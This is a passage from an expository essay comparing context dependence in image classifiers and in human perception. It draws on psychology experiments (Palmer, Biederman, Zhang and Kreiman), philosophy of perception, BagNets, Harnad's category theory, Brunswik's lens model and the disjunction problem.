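| Feature strength | Nothing, but the confounded features must be known | A prediction of which feature a model will adopt |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Each input as it arrives | Warnings about single inputs, with no estimate of accuracy |
| Labelled random sample | Inputs and labels | An estimate of accuracy with a known margin of error |

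The photographs in the deer survey were the same, so only the labels could reveal the change. A method that doesn't use labels must instead assume something about how inputs relate to labels. Rosenfeld and Garg note that no bound on error under shift is possible without assumptions.

If some labelling is possible, a fairly small sample may estimate accuracy better than any of these substitutes. If a classifier's true accuracy at a new site is 80%, an estimate from a random sample of 400 labelled images will be off by about 1.6 percentage points on average, whereas the agreement method was off by about 5 points at new hospitals and camera sites.

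## How far does human recognition depend on context?

People can recognise a cow on a beach where a context-dependent classifier may fail, but human recognition also depends on context. People make more mistakes when an object's surroundings are wrong, at least when they get only a brief look. Their trained visual skills can also be narrow, and some philosophers argue that nobody ever recognises a thing apart from its context.

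### A loaf after a kitchen

In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Palmer tested how seeing a scene affects the recognition of an object shown after it. ShortCutsTV (2017) describes the design and results in a teaching sheet. Each of 64 students looked at a line drawing of a scene and then tried to name an object. After a kitchen, the object might be a loaf, which fits the scene; a drum, which doesn't; or a mailbox, which doesn't fit but looks rather like a loaf. In a fourth condition there was no scene.

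The students correctly named 83% of the objects that fitted the scene and 63% of those shown without a scene. They named 49% of the objects that didn't fit the scene, and 40% of those that didn't fit but resembled something from it. Compared with no scene, a fitting scene multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.9, and a scene that didn't fit divided them by about 1.8.

We would expect this result from someone who sensibly combines two cues, the object's shape and the scene. A brief glimpse gives only weak evidence about shape, so the scene has a large effect on the answer. However, a student who saw only a rounded box could have inferred from the scene that it was probably a loaf. The experiment therefore shows that context affects people's answers, but it doesn't establish that context changes what they see.

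### Objects that break a scene's rules

In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) proposed that five relations distinguish a coherent scene from a collection of unrelated objects. They made drawings of scenes in which an object violated one or more of these relations.

| Relation | Example of a violation | Detectability (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None violated | | 1.70 |
| Interposition (objects hide what is behind them) | A building shows through a fire hydrant | 1.77 |
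| Probability | The hydrant is in a kitchen | 1.42 |
| Support | The hydrant floats in the air | 1.24 |
| Position | The hydrant stands on top of a mailbox in a street | 1.05 |
| Size | The hydrant is larger than a building | 0.61 |

Ninety-six students each viewed 247 scenes. On each trial, a student read the name of an object, looked at a central point and saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes and look again. A pattern of random lines then replaced the scene, with a dot marking one location. The student had to say whether the named object had been at that location, which it had on half of the trials.

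Students missed 24.9% of objects in normal positions and 45.0% of those that violated a relation. To allow for false alarms, Biederman and colleagues also calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of "yes" answers when the object was there, F is the share when it was not, and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means that the answers carry no information about the object. It fell from 1.62 with no violation to 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 with one, two and three. (The values in the table include corrections for differences between the objects, such as their size and how well the background camouflaged them.)

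A sofa floating above a street was harder to detect, but a normal hydrant in the same street was not. The violation therefore doesn't seem to stop people from understanding the scene as a whole.

The experiment also tested the theory that the visual system first works out which surfaces belong together and what rests on what, and considers meaning only after it has identified the objects. If so, violations of support and interposition should do the most harm. Instead, size and position violations did more harm than support violations, and interposition violations did none. Biederman and colleagues concluded that people use knowledge of how objects normally relate to each other while they are still identifying them. Henderson (1992), in *Object Identification in Context*, counters that support also depends on meaning, because some objects, such as balloons and birds, don't need support.

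### Do people see less, or guess differently?

Henderson also points out that knowing the name in advance lets people search for a single feature instead of identifying the object. Objects that suit a scene might also be easier to remember long enough to answer. But his main concern is guessing. Biederman and colleagues had considered the simplest kind, in which people say "no" whenever something looks out of place. That would have reduced false alarms for misplaced objects, but the false alarm rate rose by 2.7 percentage points.

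A less obvious bias could still explain some of the results. People were less likely to say "yes" by mistake when the name was improbable for the scene, such as "truck" for a kitchen. When the object at the dot violated the probability relation, the name was improbable on every trial where "yes" was the correct answer, but on only 30% of the trials where "no" was correct. The d′ for improbable objects therefore combined hits for improbable names with false alarms mostly for probable names.

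Suppose someone sees probable and improbable objects equally well, with a true d′ of 1.5 for both, but says "yes" more readily to probable names. Their hit rate is 80% and their false-alarm rate 25.5% for probable names, compared with 60% and 10.6% for improbable names. Pooling the false alarms in the experiment's proportions gives a single rate of 21%. Using that rate for both kinds of object gives a calculated d′ of 1.65 for probable objects and 1.06 for improbable ones.

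*Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* (1998) reports four experiments that tested this explanation. The first repeated the 1982 procedure and again found an advantage for objects that suited the scene. The advantage disappeared in two experiments that controlled for response bias, and in a fourth that removed the bias by making people choose between alternatives. The evidence that improbable objects are harder to see is therefore weak. (ViT-B/16 raised a similar question, because its patches sometimes yielded an object's name when its final answer was something else.)

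This criticism applies less well to objects of the wrong size or in the wrong position. "Fire hydrant" is a probable name for an object in a street scene, whatever its size or position, yet these violations had the lowest d′ values. Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, also found that people recognised objects faster and more accurately when the objects around them were in proper spatial relations. The evidence for an effect on perception is therefore stronger for a scene's spatial arrangement than for its general subject, although Henderson's point about memory could apply here too.

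### People and networks on the same pictures

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed people and networks the same altered photographs from COCO. A box marked the object's location before the picture appeared, usually for 200 milliseconds. People could type any word as their answer, which avoids the problems with yes-or-no answers. Each of the ten experiments had 80 participants. The researchers also built a network, CATNet, which processes both an enlarged crop of the object and the whole picture, and trained it only on normal photographs.

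People and CATNet both relied on context mainly when the object itself provided little evidence. People correctly named 14% of the smallest objects without their surroundings, and 4.7 times as many when they could see the whole photograph. The same change multiplied CATNet's accuracy by 2.5. For the largest objects, the surroundings raised accuracy by only a relative 10% for people and 5% for CATNet.

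The kind of context mattered too. Moderate blurring of the surroundings made no difference, but severe blurring removed their benefit. Artificial textures with the same low-level statistics as the original surroundings didn't help people. In another experiment, the researchers cut the picture into a grid and shuffled every piece except the one with the object. Shuffling a 4 × 4 grid reduced people's accuracy, but shuffling a 2 × 2 grid did not. CATNet's accuracy fell only with an 8 × 8 grid, so people seem to depend more than CATNet does on how a scene is arranged.

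The researchers also pasted objects into other photographs. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later tested more networks on these pictures, including CRTNet, a newer design that also combines a crop with the whole scene. The table gives accuracy for the largest objects. The last column is the difference in accuracy between fitting and unfitting scenes, much like the background gap on ImageNet-9.

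| | Original photograph | Object's box only | Pasted into fitting scene | Pasted into unfitting scene | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.7% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 59.0% | 11.7 |
| CRTNet | 92.9% | 83.0% | 87.7% | 66.4% | 21.3 |
| CATNet | 81.8% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 47.6% | 31.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 71.5% | 64.6% | 64.3% | 55.0% | 9.3 |
| DenseNet (sees only the box) | 74.9% | 74.9% | 67.2% | 63.5% | 3.7 |

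People's gap is about half as large as CRTNet's, though sampling error could change people's gap by about 4 points. For objects about a quarter as wide, the gaps grow to 26.3 points for people and 40.2 for CRTNet. Human recognition in a brief glimpse therefore depends considerably on context, but less than recognition by the two networks designed to use context does.

DenseNet's results help to estimate how much of the loss comes from pasting. Its input excludes the scene outside the object's box, yet its accuracy drops by 7.7 points when the object is pasted into a fitting scene. The edges of the cutout, or the few background pixels inside the box, must make the object harder to recognise. People lose a similar amount, 6.7 points, between the box alone and the fitting scene, so their full 18.4-point loss in unfitting scenes probably overstates the effect of context. Raw accuracy comparisons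 between people and networks are less reliable, because the networks were limited to 55 labels and people could type anything.

To avoid pasting objects into pictures, Bomatter and colleagues generated pictures of apartments with a 3D simulator. They lifted objects 25 centimetres into the air, moved them to unlikely places (a microwave in a bathroom) or made them two to four times larger. Each change made people less accurate at naming the objects, even enlargement, although larger objects are normally easier to name. The enlargement result fits the strong effect of size violations reported in 1982. People did much worse when a small object was both unsupported and in an unlikely place than when they saw it against plain grey or noise.

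CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89 across 12 combinations of context and object size. This is weak evidence that it uses context as people do, because a version that answered from the crop alone also reached 0.89. Any model that is less accurate on small objects than on large ones would resemble people to some extent on this measure. CATNet's correlation was between 0.87 and 0.95 in the earlier experiments but only 0.36 in the simulated apartments. All these networks were trained on photographs, so the simulator was also a new domain for them.

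### Practice that does not transfer

With practice, people get better at fine visual judgements, such as whether a line tilts slightly to the left or right. Psychologists call this perceptual learning, and its benefits are also often very specific to the domain in which people practised. In *Where practice makes perfect in texture discrimination* (1991), Karni and Sagi trained people to find a small patch of tilted lines among lines with a different tilt. The improvement did not carry over to other parts of the visual field, or to displays whose background lines had a different orientation.

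For years, the usual explanation was that training changed the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing. Cells there respond to a small part of the visual field and a narrow range of orientations, so learning in those cells should have the same limits. In a classifier, this would be like changing the encoder's early features at only one location.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Complete Transfer of Perceptual Learning across Retinal Locations Enabled by Double Training* (2008). They had people practise judging contrast at one location, which on its own brought little improvement elsewhere. When they also practised an unrelated task, such as judging orientation, at a second location, their improvement in judging contrast transferred completely to that location.

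This result is hard to explain if learning to judge contrast changes only the cells for the first location, because practice with orientation should not make the same changes in the cells for the second. Xiao and colleagues suggested that people learn the contrast task in higher brain areas that are not tied to one location. Practice with any task at a new location might then teach them to handle local conditions, such as noise in the signal. On this account, the original failure to transfer did not show where in the brain people had learned the task.

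Barbara Dosher and Zhong-Lin Lu developed a related theory, in which the early detectors mostly stay the same and training changes how much weight later stages give them. This resembles retraining a classifier's last layer. The debate continues because double training doesn't always work. In *Specificity of motion discrimination learning even with double training and staircase* (2015), Liang, Zhou and colleagues found that learning to judge directions of motion remained specific even with double training.

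Developers could use the same method to test classifiers. They could train a tumour classifier on an unrelated task with scans from a new hospital, then check whether it detects tumours in that hospital's scans better than before. If it does, the classifier had probably already learned a usable tumour category but could not apply it to the new scans.

### Recognising a part through the whole

The experiments on scene context treat an object and its surroundings as two separate sources of evidence. Holists about perception hold that what a part is depends on the whole, so they deny that people can recognise the part first and take its context into account afterwards.

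Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century often used melody as an example. Listeners hear the same tune when someone plays it in another key, even though every note changes. A single note can also sound final in one melody and unfinished in another. In Edgar Rubin's picture of a vase or two faces, viewers can see the same contour as the side of the vase or as a profile. They can't use the nose as independent evidence for a face, because the line looks like a nose only to someone who already sees a face.

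Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that all perception depends on context. He held that the simplest thing anyone can perceive is already a figure against a background, and that isolated sensations are an invention of theorists. He describes walking along a shore towards a ship that has run aground. At first its masts blend into the trees behind the dunes. Then the viewer suddenly sees them as part of the ship and realises what had looked odd about the trees.

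In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses a drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. When viewers switch from seeing the duck to seeing the rabbit, they know the lines are the same, but what was a beak is now a pair of ears. He also imagines two pictures, one with the drawing surrounded by ducks and the other with it surrounded by rabbits, where a viewer might not notice that both contain the same drawing. Wittgenstein was examining what we mean by "seeing" and did not offer a theory of how recognition works.

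Hubert Dreyfus developed a similar idea into an argument against the artificial intelligence of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A program that recognises things by their features must know which features matter and what they indicate. This depends on the situation, as a red light means one thing at a junction and another on a Christmas tree. The program must therefore recognise the situation first, which requires features whose relevance depends on a wider situation. Extra rules only postpone the problem, because someone has to decide when they apply. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they are always already in a situation, with bodies and purposes that make some things matter to them.

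One reply to the charge of circularity is that a program can identify the part and the whole together. Henderson describes models that identify a scene and its objects in parallel, each helping with the other, as some models of reading do with words and their letters. A program could compare "beak and duck" with "ears and rabbit" as complete interpretations, and nearby ducks would favour the first pair. This answers the charge, but the program still needs to know which wholes are possible and how their parts fit together. Dreyfus thought no set of rules could cover all the situations people handle. His regress argument doesn't settle whether a network can learn enough from examples.

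A holist also doesn't have to accept that seeing a duck involves the concept of a duck. Gauker (2017), in *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, argues that a perception places an object in a space of similarities. The duck-rabbit drawing is so schematic that it could be placed nearer to ducks or nearer to rabbits, and it moves from one place to the other when we switch between seeing a duck and seeing a rabbit. Gauker asks his opponents whether seeing a certain chair involves the concept "chair", "Windsor chair" or "wooden piece of furniture", and sees no good way to choose. His similarity space is somewhat like the space of an encoder's feature vectors, where similar things are also near each other.

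Palmer's results don't require holism, because adding separate evidence from the scene and the object would produce the same pattern. The shuffled photographs and the hydrant on the mailbox are better evidence for holism, since they change the arrangement but keep most of the contents. But facts about arrangement, such as "hydrants stand on pavements", could be added as further cues. The stronger holist claim would need an experiment showing that the meaning of a part changes with the whole in a way that no fixed set of cues, including relations between parts, could reproduce.

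### Classifying photographs from small patches

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) presents BagNets, a family of networks that seem to recognize objects from local features alone, which holists say cannot be done. A BagNet calculates how strongly each small square patch of a photograph, taken alone, supports every class. It then averages each class's scores over the picture, without using the positions of the patches, and chooses the class with the highest average.

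BagNets are modified versions of ResNet-50 that can't combine information across distances larger than a patch. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture, a BagNet's top five answers included the right class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, they did so for 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for image recognition.

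In a BagNet, changes to parts of the picture that are far enough apart have effects that simply add up. If ℓ(x) is the score of a class for picture x and the δ_i are the changes,

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σ δ_i) = Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ_i)]

A picture of five loose wheels would therefore provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a complete bicycle. Brendel and Bethge tested how closely ordinary networks follow this equation by masking patches separately and together. VGG-16, an older standard network, showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when pictures were scrambled into textures.

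A holist can reply that people do not recognise things this way. Brendel and Bethge note that people find the task much harder when images are scrambled, although they give no figure for human accuracy. They also found more interaction between distant parts of the image in deeper and more accurate networks, so a BagNet is a poorer model of those networks than of VGG-16.

The holist can also question what a BagNet has learned. The model often identifies the tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. Each patch has the same effect whatever surrounds it, so the fingers count as evidence for a tench even if they are holding a sandwich in a park. A person would see whose fingers they are and what they are holding.

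BagNets are nevertheless a serious problem for the claim that a feature has no usable significance until the whole has been recognised. They give each patch a fixed significance and still classify most ImageNet photographs correctly. A holist could still claim that such features stop working when the domain changes, as fingers would stop being useful evidence for a tench at a fish market. ImageNet accuracy can't test this claim, but comparing a BagNet's effective robustness with that of networks that combine distant parts could.

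## Are categories defined relative to the alternatives and cues of one environment?

Fingers in a photo are good evidence of a tench only if people rarely hold the other things pictured in the collection. In *Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad argues that any category learned from examples has this kind of limit. We learn to recognise something by telling it apart from a limited set of alternatives, and the features we use may fail when the alternatives change.

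### Mushrooms and toadstools

Harnad describes Russian immigrants in Princeton who picked wild mushrooms and invited him to eat with them. They were experienced pickers, but he was still afraid, because their way of telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones had worked on the species at home, and other species grow in America. The differences can be small. The edible Caesar's mushroom has a smooth cap and the poisonous *Amanita muscaria* has a warty one, but rain can wash the warts off.

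A mushroom picker learns which mushrooms are edible by guessing and then finding out, preferably from a teacher, whether each guess was right. Edible mushrooms are the positive instances, and poisonous ones are the negative instances, which Harnad calls the complement of the category. The complement contains only the things that the learner meets and could mistake for edible mushrooms, so it may be different in Tbilisi and in Atlanta. If it contained everything in the universe that isn't an edible mushroom, the search for distinguishing features might never end.

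A picker who sorts every mushroom correctly must be using features that are sufficient to sort them. These features don't have to be necessary, since another set might have worked as well, and they can be as complicated as "the flesh turns red when cut". But two sets of features that work equally well in Tbilisi may sort mushrooms differently in Atlanta. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues' networks had equal held-out scores but behaved differently under other conditions.

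Harnad also imagines a machine that sorts clean, flat images of trees and animals. It runs a line across a critical part of the image and counts how often the line crosses the figure. It labels the image "animal" if there are two or more crossings and "tree" otherwise. This feature is enough until someone adds a tree with a forked trunk or a stork standing on one leg. The machine then needs new features, although the old one still works on the old images.

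In the model behind these examples, a learner forms two representations of each stimulus. The iconic representation preserves the shape of the stimulus, so the learner can compare it with others. The categorical representation keeps only the features that sort the alternatives the learner has sampled so far. A picker who moves to Atlanta can therefore still see how the mushrooms there differ, but his category of edible mushrooms leaves out some of the differences that now matter. A classifier is in a similar position when its encoder computes a useful feature that its last layer doesn't use.

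### Telling cows from bison

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cows from camels, and a ranch that also keeps bison starts to use it. The table gives invented figures for how often each animal shows three features.

| Feature | Cows | Camels | Bison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short neck | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Visible horns | 70% | 1% | 90% |
| Woolly mane | 2% | 2% | 95% |

A short neck multiplies the odds of "cow" against "camel" by 49, and horns multiply them by 70. If the features are independent within each species and there are equal numbers of cows and camels, a horned animal with a short neck has a 0.9997 probability of being a cow. Most bison have both features, so the classifier will label them cows with the same confidence. But a short neck doesn't help distinguish cows from bison, and horns slightly favour "bison".

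The mane would distinguish a bison from a cow, because it multiplies the odds of "bison" against "cow" by 47.5. But it is equally common in cows and camels, so it was useless for telling them apart in training. The classifier needs photographs of bison to learn this cue. More photographs of cows won't help, even if they show cows on beaches and in snow.

This differs from the failure on the beach, where cows no longer appear against their usual background. On the ranch, cows still have all the same cues and the classifier still recognises them, but its category is too wide because it also includes bison. Even a core cue, which accompanies the category in every domain, may therefore be insufficient to identify it in some of them.

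### Who sets the alternatives?

A mushroom picker's alternatives are whatever grows nearby, while developers set a classifier's alternatives when they write its list of labels and collect the photographs.

Harnad describes the complement both as the alternatives the learner has sampled and as the things the learner is in danger of confusing. These can differ even in the environment where the learner learned the category. If a poisonous species near Tbilisi is so rare that the picker has never seen it, his features are insufficient there too, and he can't know that they are. He uses those features because of the alternatives he has sampled, but his safety depends on the ones he might meet.

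One objection is that a mushroom is edible or poisonous whatever grows beside it, so the features are relative to the alternatives but the category is not. Harnad can accept most of this, because he offers a theory of sorting and labelling rather than a theory of meaning, and he says that a picker who chooses a poisonous mushroom has misidentified it. But he also suggests that the picker may have learned to recognise "schmedible" mushrooms rather than edible ones. The disjunction problem is whether to call such a case an error or a different category.

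A learner that has studied only cows can model how they look and reject anything that looks too different, but it can't tell how well its threshold separates cows from other animals. A threshold that accepts 95% of cows might accept few bison or nearly all of them, and the learner needs some information about bison to find out which.

Some features do distinguish a category from every possible alternative. Having three sides distinguishes triangles from all other polygons, including ones that nobody has drawn yet. Harnad allows for exact features in finite tasks, and a definition, like a finite list, can make them possible by fixing the alternatives in advance. We can't check a definition of a cow from a photograph, because whether an animal is a cow depends largely on its ancestry.

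### Categories with no alternatives

Harnad teaches his audience the word "laylek" to show what happens when a category has no complement. He points to some people and some objects, calling each one a laylek, then says that all events, ideas and experiences are layleks too. Nobody can work out what a laylek is, because everything is one.

"What it is like to be a bachelor" is a less extreme case. Harnad had never been married, so he had sampled only positive instances. He could still form a provisional category from other people's reports and experiences of his own that resembled marriage, and he could test it by marrying.

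No such test exists for "what it is like to be conscious", since nobody can experience having no experience. Dreaming and drowsiness don't count as negative instances, because they are experiences too. "Things that exist" cannot have a complement either. Unicorns don't work as negative instances, because nobody can point one out to a learner, and the idea of a unicorn does exist. Harnad suspects that we invent alternatives to such categories by analogy and so treat them as ordinary ones, and that some old philosophical problems come from this.

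A category can have a complement that is easy to overlook. Noam Chomsky argued that children must have innate rules of grammar because they almost never hear ungrammatical sentences being corrected. Harnad replies that a child who hears a correct sentence may compare it with the one she would have said herself. Her unspoken sentence would then be a negative instance, although no observer could count it.

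### The lens model

In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), the psychologist Egon Brunswik also thought that perception is adapted to particular surroundings, but he focused mainly on how reliable cues are. People want to know about distal variables, which are properties of things in the world, such as the size of a tree. But their senses receive only proximal cues, such as the size of the tree's image on the retina. A small image may come from a small tree or a distant one, so the perceiver must combine it with other uncertain cues.

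In diagrams of his lens model, lines spread out from the distal variable to the cues and come together again at the judgement, like light passing through a lens. Three correlations describe the process:

- The ecological validity of a cue is its correlation with the distal variable in a given environment.
- Cue utilisation is the correlation between a cue and the perceiver's judgements.
- Achievement is the correlation between the distal variable and the judgements.

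(As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, many researchers now use "ecological validity" for how well an experiment represents the real world, which is a different idea.)

The model also applies to judgements that take more thought. Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik, used it in 1955 to study ten clinical psychologists who estimated IQs from four features of patients' responses to an inkblot test. According to the Brunswik Society (2025), each psychologist judged 78 patients, and their median achievement was 0.47.

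Brunswik reports early estimates of the ecological validity of distance cues in magazine photographs. They were about 0.6 for an object's height in the picture, 0.4 for the number of things between two objects, and 0.2 for brightness. He warned that these figures were tentative, since each came from 75 instances in only 12 pictures. If a cue is missing, perceivers can use another. He thought a well-adjusted perceiver should rely most heavily on the most valid cues.

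A change of alternatives can be described in the same terms. In the invented ranch figures, having horns correlates with being a cow at 0.72 when the cows are mixed with an equal number of camels, but at −0.25 when the same cows are mixed with an equal number of bison.

### One perceiver in two places

Suppose someone uses two cues to judge how far away objects are, their height in the field of view and their image size. On an open plain, more distant objects on the ground appear higher, closer to the horizon. In a large hall where most objects are lamps hanging from the ceiling, more distant lamps appear lower. A smaller image is a sign of distance in both places.

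Let r₁ and r₂ be the ecological validities of the cues, w₁ and w₂ the weights that the perceiver gives them, and ρ the correlation between the cues. If all variables have a standard deviation of 1 and the judgement is the weighted sum of the cues, then

achievement = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ρ)

The perceiver learned on the plain, where the cues are uncorrelated and have validities of 0.7 and 0.5. The best weights there equal the validities, and the perceiver keeps using them in the hall.

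| | Open plain | Hall with lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of height in view | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| Validity of small image | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Utilisation of height in view | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Utilisation of small image | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Achievement | 0.86 | −0.03 |
| Best possible achievement with these cues | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The perceiver uses the cues in the same way in both places, but achievement falls from 0.86 to about zero because the cues cancel each other in the hall. The hall still contains useful information, and a perceiver with weights of −0.4 and 0.5 would reach 0.64 there. A perceiver who used only image size would score 0.50 in both places, and would resemble the rule that used only the shape of cows and camels.

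Achievement can also fall when both validities stay the same. If the two cues on the plain had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry some of the same information, and the same perceiver would reach only 0.71. So we need the correlations between cues, as well as their validities, to describe an environment.

### Why situations must be sampled

If achievement depends on the environment, an experiment on a few convenient stimuli shows only how well people do with those stimuli. Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard because they took care to test enough people but paid little attention to how many things those people judged. One study of whether people can judge intelligence from photographs had 63 judges but only 12 children to be judged. In another case, reported in a newspaper, a crowd tried to tell a railway president from a criminal, so there were only two people to judge.

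Adding judges doesn't make up for having too few objects to judge. In one of his own studies, Brunswik found a correlation of 0.62 between two kinds of rating of 46 photographs, with a standard error of 0.09 from the choice of photographs. With only 12 photographs, the standard error would have been about 0.18, however many people had rated them. Similarly, testing 100 classifiers at two hospitals provides little evidence about how they would perform at a third.

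His remedy was representative design, in which researchers sample situations from the environment they want to draw conclusions about. The usual alternative is systematic design, where the experimenter controls each variable. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, explain why he distrusted it. If people judge the size of objects at a fixed distance, a larger object always has a larger image, so the experiment can't separate the two. If the experimenter instead combines every size with every distance equally often, the natural correlations disappear, and some combinations may never occur in real life.

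Brunswik tried out representative design on the perception of size. Over four weeks, a researcher repeatedly interrupted a student's daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. In the 93 situations Brunswik analysed, her estimates had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true sizes, using logarithms. For the 59 objects larger than 10 centimetres, the correlation was still 0.95. The size of the retinal image had a correlation of only 0.14 with true size for these objects, so she must have been taking distance into account.

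The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds, because the largest object was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest. With a range that wide, even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of three hardly affected the correlation. The sample came from one student's life, and Brunswik admitted that it might not represent "life" perfectly. In a passage that Hoffrage and Hertwig quote, he argued that it was still more varied and representative than any laboratory design could be.

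The survey also provides some evidence that people use cues according to their validity. For the larger objects, image size correlated −0.34 with distance and −0.47 with the student's estimates of distance.

Unrepresentative tests can fail to predict performance in practice. During the Second World War, recruits took a depth perception test in which they lined up rods using almost no cue except the difference between the two eyes' images. The results had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers judged depth in tasks such as landing an aeroplane. Brunswik thought this was predictable because the test's cues had almost nothing in common with those available to a pilot.

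The stimuli researchers choose also affect what they find in individual detectors. Nastase (2021), in *Toward a More Ecological Cognitive Neuroscience*, points out that the orientation preferences of cells in the primary visual cortex look orderly in controlled experiments but shift in response to natural images.

Systematic tests are still useful for measuring cue utilisation. For example, researchers can paste a cow onto every kind of background to find out how much a classifier relies on the background. They can't use this test to predict how many mistakes the classifier will make at a real site, because that depends on how often cows stand on each background there. They can estimate the error rate from a representative sample of images from the site, but that sample may contain too few unusual backgrounds to measure how much the classifier relies on the background.

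### What counts as one environment?

Someone who wants a representative sample must first decide what it should represent. Dhami and colleagues call this the problem of the reference class, and note that Brunswik admitted he had not precisely defined the reference class for his size survey.

What we count as one environment can greatly change the answer. If we treat the plain and the hall as one environment and sample equally from both, height in view has an average validity of 0.15, which isn't its validity in either place. The best fixed weights for the mixture give an achievement of 0.68 on the plain and 0.36 in the hall. A perceiver who notices which place she is in and adjusts her weights can reach 0.86 and 0.64.

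This suggests that, in practice, researchers can treat two places as one environment if the same weights work about equally well in both. But they can't use this definition to support the claim that perceivers do well in their own environment, because the claim would then be true by definition. For that claim, they have to define the environment in some other way, for example by the places where the perceiver learned.

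Another objection is that representative design is too much work. Brunswik agreed that it was a formidable task. Hammond proposed using laboratory tasks that reproduce only the formal properties of an environment, such as the number of cues, their validities and their correlations. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which Hammond and others used this approach with 21 highway engineers, who judged the safety of 40 real highways from ten cues. The researchers took eight of the cues from official records and measured the other two from videotapes. This approach is more practical, but it relies on researchers having already identified the cues that matter. For example, researchers making a laboratory copy of the cow and camel domain would have no reason to include manes.

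Representative samples also miss rare things. If one mushroom in a thousand is a death cap, a random sample of 200 mushrooms will contain none about 82% of the time. Dhami and colleagues describe Mats Björkman's proposal to favour sampling the situations that matter most for people's adaptation to the real world. They think this dilutes the idea of representative design, and such a sample would give a misleading figure for overall achievement. But it would be much better for learning to avoid poisonous mushrooms. A developer may therefore need a representative sample to estimate a classifier's accuracy and a deliberately unbalanced one to find the alternatives it misclassifies.

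### Do some cues hold everywhere?

James J. Gibson, a psychologist of perception, agreed that laboratory situations are often untypical of life, but he did not think that perceivers have to rely on uncertain cues. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that the light around an observer contains patterns that specify the surfaces and events that produced them. A perceiver who detects such a pattern does not need to infer its probable cause. Remez (2016) sets out premises behind this kind of claim. Objects and events cause patterns in the energy that reaches a perceiver, and each pattern is specific to its source, so perception can, at least hypothetically, be accurate and direct.

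For example, on level ground the horizon crosses every standing object at the height of the observer's eyes. If those eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground and the top of a post appears as far above the horizon as its base does below, the post is 3.2 metres tall, whatever its distance. In the terms of the lens model, the proportion of the post above the horizon is perfectly related to its height in eye-heights, even though the size of its image is not.

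However, the relation depends on constraints. It gives the wrong answer if the post stands in a ditch, and it doesn't apply to a hanging lamp. A follower of Brunswik could say that the cue is only as reliable as the assumption that things stand on level ground, which is uncertain. Gibson's followers can reply that gravity and solid ground are lasting features of life on Earth, so perceivers can rely on them without estimating their probability each time.

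The two sides may be closer than they seem, since a specifying pattern can be described as a cue that is perfectly valid within certain limits. (The philosopher Ruth Millikan's "local signs" are also reliable only within limits.) But Gibson's approach has an advantage when the limits are known. We can work out from geometry, in advance, that we will misjudge hanging lamps if we rely on the horizon, whereas we can't tell from a correlation measured on the plain whether it will hold in the hall.

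That advantage is harder to get for categories such as "cow". The laws of optics determine how a post's height affects its image, but no comparable law prevents other things from looking like cows. A calf of an unfamiliar breed may lack the usual features, and a good plastic model may have all of them.

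## When a detector responds to the wrong thing, is it mistaken or is its category different?

Harnad suggested that a picker who misjudges an American mushroom may have learned to recognise "schmedible" mushrooms all along. The same may be true of a feature detector in a network. Suppose a classifier learned to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, and one of its detectors responded to all the cows and none of the camels. If that detector now responds to a camel on grass, it may be a cow detector responding in error, or it may have learned to detect grass.

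At least three categories fit the training photographs: "cow", "grass", and "cow or any animal on grass". For each one, the table shows what the detector should do if it represents that category.

| Picture | "Cow" | "Cow or any animal on grass" | "Grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (in training) | respond | respond | respond |
| Camel on sand (in training) | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| Camel on grass | ignore | respond | respond |
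| Cow on sand | respond | respond | ignore |
| Empty meadow | ignore | ignore | respond |

The detector's response to the camel is a mistake only if its category is "cow". Experiments can show which pictures the detector responds to, but not what its category is. If it responds to empty meadows and ignores cows on sand, we know that grass causes the response, but it could still be a good detector of grass or a bad detector of cows.

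### A horse, or a cow at night

Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to explain, in purely physical terms, how a brain state can be about something. On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, this theory implies that a state can never be wrong. In an example usually credited to Jerry Fodor, someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. If every cause of the "horse" state is part of its meaning, the state means "horse or cow at night", and the person was right. This is called the disjunction problem, after the unwanted "or".

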